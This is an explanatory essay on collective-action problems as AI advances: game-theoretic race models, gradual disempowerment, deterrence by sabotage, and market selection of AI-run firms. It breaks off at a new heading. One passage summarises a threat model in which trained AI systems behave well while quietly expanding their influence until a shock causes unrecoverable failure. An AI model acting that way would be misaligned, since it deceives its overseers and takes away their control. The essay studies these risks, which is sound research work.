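# How competing economies, states and cultures produce outcomes nobody intends as AI advances

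## Collective outcomes that no actor intends

When a car with a flat tyre sits beside a busy road, each passing driver slows very slightly to look, and the small delays can add up to a massive jam. Zeckhauser (1989), in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling*, gives roadside gawking as one of the everyday patterns that the economist Thomas Schelling noticed and others overlooked. No driver wants the jam, but none can end it alone, because each has already sat through the queue by the time they reach the car and would save almost no time by not looking.

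For more than two centuries, economists and sociologists have studied results like this one, which follow from many people's choices but which none of them chose. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took up the problem more recently. Companies, governments and communities each respond to their own incentives while machines become able to replace people as workers, officials, soldiers, buyers and carriers of ideas. These writers ask what the separate decisions add up to and whether anyone would want the result.

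An *actor* is anything that chooses among options and gains or loses by the result, such as a person, a company, a government or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). An *incentive* is anything that makes one option more rewarding to an actor than another. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to someone other than the actor who chose the action, such as the delay a driver causes for the cars behind by slowing down to stare at something.

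A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Schelling (1978), in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, gives the example of a hanged man, whose body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging.

A *feedback loop* is a circular chain of causes. Positive feedback strengthens a change. In a bank run, for example, each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a shortage raises the price of bread and the higher price draws in more bakers. An *emergent outcome* is a pattern in a whole group that no member planned. In *Tipping Points*, Young cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's distinction between planned order, which a central authority imposes, and spontaneous order, which arises as the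 parts adjust to one another. Emergent outcomes are spontaneous in this sense, and an orderly one isn't necessarily good.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the simplest model of a bad collective outcome, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat without knowing what the other will do. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat.

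| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and since the game is symmetrical, B reasons the same way. Both cheat and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

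Mutual cheating is the game's only Nash equilibrium. When both players cheat, a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 3 points to 5 by cheating. Both players end up worse off than if they had cooperated because of an externality. Cheating raises a player's own score by 1 or 2 points but lowers the other player's by 3 or 4, and that loss is not part of the cheater's payoff.

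The players in this example are neither stupid nor malicious, and more intelligence would not help. If each player had a perfectly loyal AI adviser, every adviser would recommend cheating. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with the actors they work for does not prevent conflict when those actors' interests diverge.

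The model assumes that the players meet once, cannot make a binding agreement and care only about their own points. Real actors often meet again, sign contracts or care what happens to each other, and any of these can change the result. The payoffs describe a pressure that people may or may not resist.

### When self-interest serves others

Unintended outcomes can also be very good. The standard example is Adam Smith's "invisible hand", by which a person who seeks only his own gain is led "to promote an end which was no part of his intention", the public interest. The economics site Econlib classes this as a positive unintended consequence.

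*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas, most of them working for their own benefit, together maintain a supply chain that lets people in rich countries buy coffee reliably. Self-interest succeeds here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, because the choice that is best for each side is also best for the pair. If a customer values a cup at $4, and the café makes it for $2 and sells it for $3, each gains $1 by trading and nothing by refusing.

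If smoke from the roasting does $3 of damage to a neighbour, the customer and café still gain $1 each and still trade, but the three together are $1 worse off. A $3 tax on the smoke would raise the café's cost to $5, more than the customer will pay, so the café would have to roast more cleanly or stop. The good result therefore depended on the people who decided also bearing the costs.

Buyers also need money to steer production, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that most buyers have it because they can do useful work. Markets have no built-in ethics. Human demand sustains a widespread trade in trafficked people, as Kulveit and colleagues note.

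### The economy, the state and culture

A *societal system* is a large set of actors and rules with a common function. Three matter most here. The economy produces and distributes goods, and the state makes and enforces rules and defends its territory. Culture, in the broad sense, covers the beliefs, practices, values, art and media that people pass on. The same people take part in all three systems. A nurse, for example, may also vote and read novels. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that other systems could be added, such as law or research, but think these three are enough to show the problem.

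People affect these systems in two ways. *Explicit influence* is deliberate steering, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to teach in schools. *Implicit influence* arises because a system cannot run without people's labour, taxes, obedience or attention. A government that needs willing taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them fairly content even when no election is near.

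Explicit influence depends on implicit influence more than the definitions suggest. A strike is an explicit act, but it has force only because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works only if the company needs those customers. Even a vote depends on officials who carry out the result. If much explicit influence works this way, a machine that can do a striker's job takes away the striker's bargaining power as well as the wage. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

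### How the idea developed

The argument that unintended collective outcomes can be bad is nearly as old as the argument that they can be good. In 1832 the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why cattle on common land were so "puny and stunted" compared with those in neighbouring enclosures. According to Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he answered that a herdsman who adds an animal to a full pasture keeps the whole gain but shares the loss with everyone else.

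In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton examined why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. The reasons he gave include ignorance, error and an overriding interest in the immediate result. But people do anticipate some unintended outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can foresee a result that neither wants. Warnings help people who have failed to foresee a result, but do little when people foresee it and would lose too much by acting differently.

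The biologist Garrett Hardin made Lloyd's pasture famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He put a herdsman's gain from one more animal at nearly +1 and his share of the overgrazing at only a fraction of -1, so the herdsman keeps adding animals. This leads to ruin only if the total loss from each animal is larger than its owner's gain, since the group would break even if the two were equal. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but causes a loss of 2, or 0.2 per herdsman. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, in which a herdsman gains 0.8 by adding an animal, but if all ten add one, each earns 1, loses 2 (ten shares of 0.2) and ends up 1 worse off than before.

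Hardin applied the same calculation to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. He concluded that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system at the time. A plainsman who killed a bison only for its tongue did little harm when the herds were vast, but the same act would appal people when only a few thousand animals remained. The point also applies to automation. If one firm replaces its clerks with software, the place of people in the economy barely changes, but it may change a great deal if a million firms do the same. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that many communities had managed their commons well under rules they made themselves.

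Schelling extended the subject from pastures to nearly everything people do around each other. He wrote that how well each person adapts to their surroundings is a different matter from how satisfactory people collectively make those surroundings. We therefore can't infer the quality of a society from the good sense of its members, or the reverse.

The essayist Scott Alexander gave the problem its best-known nickname, Moloch, after the god to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice children. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes "multipolar traps", competitions in which a rival can get ahead by sacrificing some value that nobody is competing over. The others must follow or lose, and the value disappears. Alexander argued that spare resources, physical limits and coordination, among other things, hold such traps back, and he expected technology to weaken these restraints. He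 also warned that a central authority that can coordinate everyone can tyrannise everyone, and gave Stalin as the example. The argument that competition eliminates such values is most convincing where competition is close to perfect. In most of life it is not, and firms, universities and even kingdoms have kept plenty of habits that put them at some disadvantage.

The turning point in the AI literature was *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. It offered two alternatives to the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a single malicious system takes its makers by surprise, a scenario Christiano thought unlikely. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. For example, police forces want less crime but measure reported crimes, and investors want control over resources but measure wealth on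 paper. At first, improving the measure also advances the goal. Under strong enough optimisation it stops doing so, and the police end up lowering the figures by suppressing complaints. People correct such failures until the system grows too complex for them to follow. Because many of them are getting richer meanwhile, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

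Christiano's second story is about patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats do. Training might accidentally produce AI systems that do this, because behaving well in training is also a good way to gain influence. They would be useful and look harmless until some shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, set off failures from which people could not recover. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, but his first story does not depend on them.

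### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues developed that slower story into a full argument. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of both explicit and implicit influence through many small replacements of people by AI, with no sudden takeover. They call a societal system "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they make six claims:

1. Societal systems are at present fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
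2. Two things keep them aligned: explicit human action, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on each other, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in the rest.
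6. If the drift goes far enough, and especially if it happens in several systems at once, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case they could not even secure their own survival.

All of this can happen with AI systems that deceive no one and follow their instructions. It requires only that actors who hand work and decisions to machines do better than those who hold back, which is another form of the incentive to cheat. Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in a position paper rather than an experimental study, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, and called for research that would "better characterize civilization-scale multi-agent dynamics".

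History supports the first claim. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, grants that societies wage wars and pollute, but observes that humanity has become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The dispute is over what caused this progress. If it was mainly constitutions, elections and property rights, people could let machines do their jobs and still keep control, provided those institutions held. But if the institutions lasted because rulers and employers needed people, they may not survive once that need ends. The third claim depends on which explanation is right, and no past society has relied on its people so little that it could settle the question directly. The answer does not affect the fourth claim, because an AI system that makes a casino's games more addictive is harmful whether or not the casino still employs croupiers.

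80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, and it lists several objections. One is that advanced AI will help people solve this problem too, if they avoid its other dangers. It might, and good advice would be very useful to governments trying to reach an agreement, but advice alone does not change incentives. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours sketches, a company's board overrules its AI systems and the share price collapses because the AI systems' strategy was better.

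### Relative and absolute disempowerment

For each system, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from a more severe one. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live as well as before or better, but their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they lose things they need, such as food, basic freedom or the ability to understand the world around them.

In the economy, the relative form would look like prosperity. Output grows quickly, and people live on investments or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to produce. In the absolute form, people cannot afford necessities even though measured output is high. This could happen because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because companies mainly supply one another, which some authors call a production web.

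In the relative form, the state still holds elections, crime is lower and public services are better, but officials rely on AI for legislation that neither they nor voters can really judge. In the absolute form, the government treats its citizens as a nuisance to manage, under laws they cannot understand.

Using modern tools, many Indigenous peoples of North America now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before, but their cultures are marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole might become similarly marginal within a culture made mostly by machines. In the absolute form of this outcome, people would be unable to follow the culture around them, or AI systems would use them as a resource in ideological contests with one another.

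It is debatable whether the relative form is a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions might look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. Kulveit and colleagues say the cultural version is not obviously bad in itself, but they regard the economic version as an enormous loss even if living standards hold up, because humanity could no longer decide what its resources are used for. A more practical worry is that people who are comfortable but have no leverage depend on the systems around them continuing to treat them well, and would have little power to object if that treatment got worse.

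## Races between companies and between states

In a *race*, each actor gains by moving faster or with less care, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Suppose two companies are building the same kind of powerful AI system, and each plans six months of safety tests before release. A company that cuts its tests to five months is more likely to finish first. It counts only part of the risk it adds, because much of the damage from a bad release would fall on others, including its rival. Once the rival also cuts its tests to five months, neither company has gained a lead, both products are more dangerous, and each company still has a reason to cut another month. They stop cutting only when the extra risk to themselves outweighs the better chance of winning.

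This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can cheat a little or a lot. A simple model can show which few quantities determine how much they cheat.

### How much safety a team gives up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

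A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's *enmity* towards the others. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

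- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so taking the win from a rival is worth the difference, se. The team gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its project is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The team loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). If μ is at least ne, the teams choose complete safety.

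With μ = 1, two fully hostile teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose s = 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Two half-hostile teams (e = 0.5) choose complete safety. In this model, halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

The two hostile teams would both prefer to be careful. If both chose complete safety, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5% of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.536, while its careful rival's would fall to 0.405. Once both have cut their safety to 0.5, each again wins half the time, but half of those wins are disasters, so each has an expected payoff of only 0.25.

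### What rivals know about each other

When Armstrong and colleagues let the teams learn about capabilities, disaster became more likely. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

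A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking large risks, so it takes them. When all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on Δ, the best team's lead over the next one. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to s − Δ. It prefers to lose if s(1 − e), its payoff from the leader's win, is at least s − Δ. The leader can therefore stay ahead only with a safety level of at most Δ/e, which is almost zero in a close race. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell a close race from an easy one, so they choose the same level of safety for both.

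The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other, so these results do not show that secrecy makes AI safer in general. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research and institutions improve. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

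*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which firms can permanently stop developing. If news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, there can be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, which eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Very fast news restores that equilibrium. Information about a rival therefore seems most useful when firms can respond quickly to each other's restraint, and most dangerous when their decisions are final.

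### How careless conduct spreads

Companies may copy competitors who are doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study this possibility with a population of virtual developers who race in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and advances at a higher speed, v, but with probability p suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. A conditionally safe developer starts safely and then copies its rival's previous move.

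When the final prize is large and close, it outweighs the cost of precautions and any earnings along the way. Let 1 stand for what each of two safe developers earns per round by sharing the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish v times as fast and risk losing it, so each earns v(1 − p). An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2v(1 − p), while the safe developer gets nothing. With v = 1.5 and p = 0.6, the payoffs are:

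| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer earns** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer earns** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose unsafe developers move v times as fast as safe ones but run a risk p of disaster. Safe conduct is better for the whole population when 1 > v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/v. But unsafe conduct spreads if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which happens when p < 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, developers therefore end up behaving unsafely, to their common loss, when p is between 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78 they choose safety without regulation. Below 0.33 the extra speed is worth the risk even for the group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do harm. They also find that safe developers tend to do better when the prize is far away, because earnings at each step then matter more.

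A regulator would struggle to apply these limits because nobody knows p for advanced AI. The calculation also counts only the developers' earnings. If a setback harmed the public as well, safe conduct would be better for society even at lower values of p.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a similar race with 338 people. In each round, a participant could advance one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, or their prediction that attitudes to risk would predict people's choices.

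Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the previous round. Falling behind also tended to make people less careful, though this effect was weaker and depended on what they had just done. Both patterns would be expected in a race, but the researchers looked for them only after their main predictions had failed, so the findings need to be tested in a new study. The participants were not AI developers, and they put only themselves at risk.

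### Whether AI companies are racing

Some heads of AI companies say they are in a race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. Several other American AI leaders backed Amodei's call for a slower pace that September.

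Statements like these are easy to make, and critics of the call said government intervention could mainly protect established firms. A company's wish for common rules can be both sincere and self-interested because, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains, such rules relieve it of the pressure to keep up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is little evidence on how well these work over time. Records of what companies do, such as whether they shorten their tests after a rival's release, would be better evidence of how they respond to competition than their leaders' statements.

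*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing could affect the speed and risk of AI development. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the same rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance.

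The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that each lab would choose to spend half its computing power on research. These figures are therefore not evidence that real labs are racing. A more useful result is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Companies may also race even when they expect a bad outcome. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks), even though they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

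All this matters less if the race has no single winner. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 9 developers of language models for mental work in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while better models became available at lower prices. Although more competitors mean more danger in most of the theoretical models above, coming second is not a disaster if dozens of companies can sell similar products, so e in Armstrong and colleagues' model is low.

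*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead a firm to release its product too early, to get ahead of its rivals, or too late, because it is waiting to learn from their experiments. The strongest reason to expect a single winner is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI, in which case a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking.

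### The case against a race between states

The same expectation is behind calls for the United States to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a race would defeat its own purpose. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that the case for racing needs: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

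If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or try to steal the results. It would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought it could win. A rival that did not understand the stakes would give the United States no reason to hurry, and a project of that size would be very hard to hide. A rival that thought it could win would have to be so close behind that the United States had no time for caution.

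The United States might also lose control of the system. A decisive lead requires extremely rapid progress, because slower gains would let other states catch up. Rapid progress leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their own country and might destroy the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

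Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back unless the other races. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Restraint is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better whenever q is above 1/9, so even weak trust is enough to justify holding back.

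That conclusion depends heavily on the low value assigned to a lone victory. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, q would have to exceed one half, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that is sure of its good intentions and its ability to control the system may well value victory that highly.

Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a state would race. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building it, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore decides to build. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse that decision, and Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a project that needs enormous data centres.

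A trust dilemma does not guarantee a good outcome either. In the model of Han and colleagues, at v = 1.5 and p = 0.7, an unsafe developer earns 0.9 against a safe rival, less than the 1 it would earn by being safe. Unsafe conduct spreads anyway, because a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one. Two governments that distrust each other could reach the same result even if neither wants dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to Taiwan as a place where the added tension could turn a crisis into a war.

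The assumption of a decisive advantage may also be wrong. If AI improves gradually and spreads from country to country, rivals can roughly keep pace. They then have less reason to race all-out or to attack each other, though they would still compete over technology in the ordinary way. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. That might be difficult if companies were already working towards superintelligence for commercial reasons.

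### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could use the threat of attack to restrain one another. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no state could trust a rival that alone possessed superintelligence, so each has a strong reason to sabotage any project that comes close. States could probably do this, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to seek dominance. MAIM's supporters want states to make these threats more predictable by discussing which activities would provoke sabotage, agreeing on inspections and starting with mild measures.

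Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but sabotage of a rival's AI project must come before the project succeeds, so states have to see the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often will not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government might miss a breakthrough like that, or it might mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it.

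Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They also say that a threat can work without a precise threshold, as when the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) treats sufficient time as a basic condition, since rivals must be able to detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it before it goes further. This creates a difficulty for MAIM, because faster automated research makes a small lead more likely to be decisive but also leaves less time to notice and respond.

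Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raised a different objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would through sabotage, so it may prefer to carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection.

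*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Companies still have good reasons to improve their security, since thieves and spies want their models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that leaders would order such strikes, because destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation and states have mostly used sabotage in wartime. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of the RAND critique, holds that the threat is not credible unless a country is prepared to use nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years for states to build a more verifiable arrangement. It is more plausible in that limited role than as a basis for lasting peace.

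### Races that begin by mistake

A race can start because actors wrongly believe they are already in one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two half-hostile teams would both choose complete safety. But if one mistakenly believes that the other has cut its safety to 0.5, its best response is to cut its own to about 0.67, which creates a real danger. If each team can then see what the other is doing and respond to it, both return to complete safety. But fully hostile teams would settle at 0.5, and real companies and governments seldom see each other's precautions clearly.

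Mistaken beliefs about what the winner would gain can have the same effect. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race between states to the expectation that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Nobody has tested that expectation. AI Frontiers observes that the major American labs name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while leading Chinese labs speak of helping their country lead the world in AI by 2030. The two sides may not be pursuing the same goal, although either could still draw the other into a race. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making America's own AI ecosystem more resilient instead of threatening a rival's project. A country would have less reason to take risks to win if it could withstand coming second.

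## How competition selects which actors survive

An industry can become heavily automated even if no manager ever decides to automate. Suppose one firm in a hundred runs on AI from the day it opens, and the other 99 never use it. If the AI-run firm grows faster than the others, its share of the industry rises every year, even though no firm has changed how it works. Selection changes which companies make up most of the industry, so unlike a race, it doesn't require companies to change their conduct in response to rivals.

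*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to technology. Members of a population must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes. Microsoft gave its browser Internet Explorer an advantage by preventing users from removing it, but people still left for better browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. Chrome's design spread partly by winning users and partly because Microsoft copied it for its new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology.

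### The replicator equation

A short formula describes how the make-up of a population changes:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

- x is the share of the population that belongs to one type, between 0 and 1.
- t is time, here in years, and dx/dt is the rate at which the share changes.
- f is the growth rate of that type, which biologists call its fitness.
- f̄ (read "f-bar") is the average growth rate of the whole population, with each type weighted by its share.

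A type gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly, even if it is still growing.

Suppose companies that delegate their decisions to AI start with 1% of a market and grow at rate f per year, while all the others grow at rate g. Let x be the delegating companies' market share and s = f − g their growth advantage. The average growth rate is f̄ = xf + (1 − x)g, so their share changes at rate dx/dt = x(f − f̄) = sx(1 − x). The ratio of their share to everyone else's, x/(1 − x), then grows exponentially at rate s. It starts at 1/99 and reaches 1, when the two groups are equal, after ln(99)/s years, or about 4.6/s.

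| Delegating companies' share | Advantage of 3% a year | Advantage of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | start | start |
| 10% | 80 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 153 years | 15 years |
| 99% | 306 years | 31 years |

The early stages are easy to miss. With a 3% advantage, the delegating companies still have only about 1.3% of the market after ten years, compared with 17% if their advantage is 30%.

The other companies can lose share without shrinking. If they grow by 2% a year, they are about 21 times their original size by the time their share has fallen to half. This kind of selection therefore leads first to relative disempowerment, and to absolute disempowerment only if the faster-growing companies also outbid people for necessities.

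The example also assumes that the advantage stays constant. A 3% advantage would have to last for five or six generations of managers, through new laws, new technologies and every attempt by rivals to copy it. A 30% advantage would have to last for much less time, so how worrying selection is depends heavily on how large an advantage AI gives.

### How strongly markets select firms

Economists have measured how much of an industry's progress comes from replacing firms and how much from firms improving. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found that almost all the growth in retail output per worker came from more productive shops replacing less productive ones. The shops that stayed open improved little. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains.

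In manufacturing, by contrast, the same economists had earlier attributed only about a quarter of American productivity growth between 1977 and 1987 to factories opening and closing, and about half to improvements within existing ones. Managers did change how they ran their factories, so the replicator equation would have described only part of the growth.

A lot of inefficiency also survives market competition. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2011) reports that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Quick and strict selection would have driven the less productive factory out of business.

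Markets don't reward efficiency alone. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied makers of simple products such as concrete, ice and sugar, and found that demand for a factory's product affected its survival more than its technical efficiency did. In the replicator equation, fitness (f) depends on profit, which depends on what customers want and what the law allows. A company that delegates everything to AI may be more efficient and still lose to one whose customers like dealing with people.

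### Competition and what societies can choose

Whole societies compete too. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that economic and military competition limits what they can choose in the long run. A society can reject a technology or a way of organising work for any reason. But if this makes it much poorer or weaker than its neighbours, it may eventually have to copy them, or they may conquer or outgrow it. Over centuries, most of the surviving arrangements will be ones that brought wealth and power, whether or not people liked living under them. Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade for more than two centuries, but after American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, it industrialised and rearmed within a few decades.

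Sociologists who study particular inventions find that people shape them at every stage. Dafoe accepted that people can have this influence in one town or one decade, even if competition determines the outcome for a civilisation over several centuries.

*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes later work by Morgan MacInnes and Dafoe, who argue that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. According to Schaeffer's notes in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), the argument starts from the fact that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions, and a technology that looks harmless can make life worse if it gives harsher institutions a bigger boost. Suppose a free society grows by 3% a year and a repressive one by 2%, and a new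 technology raises those rates to 3.5% and 4%. Both societies get richer, but the repressive one's share of their combined output now grows instead of shrinking.

Liam Patell replied at the same workshop that with only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. The number of competitors matters as well as how fiercely they compete. A world dominated by a few large powers may be closer to Patell's case than to a crowded market where someone is always trying a harsher method.

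### Selection among AI systems

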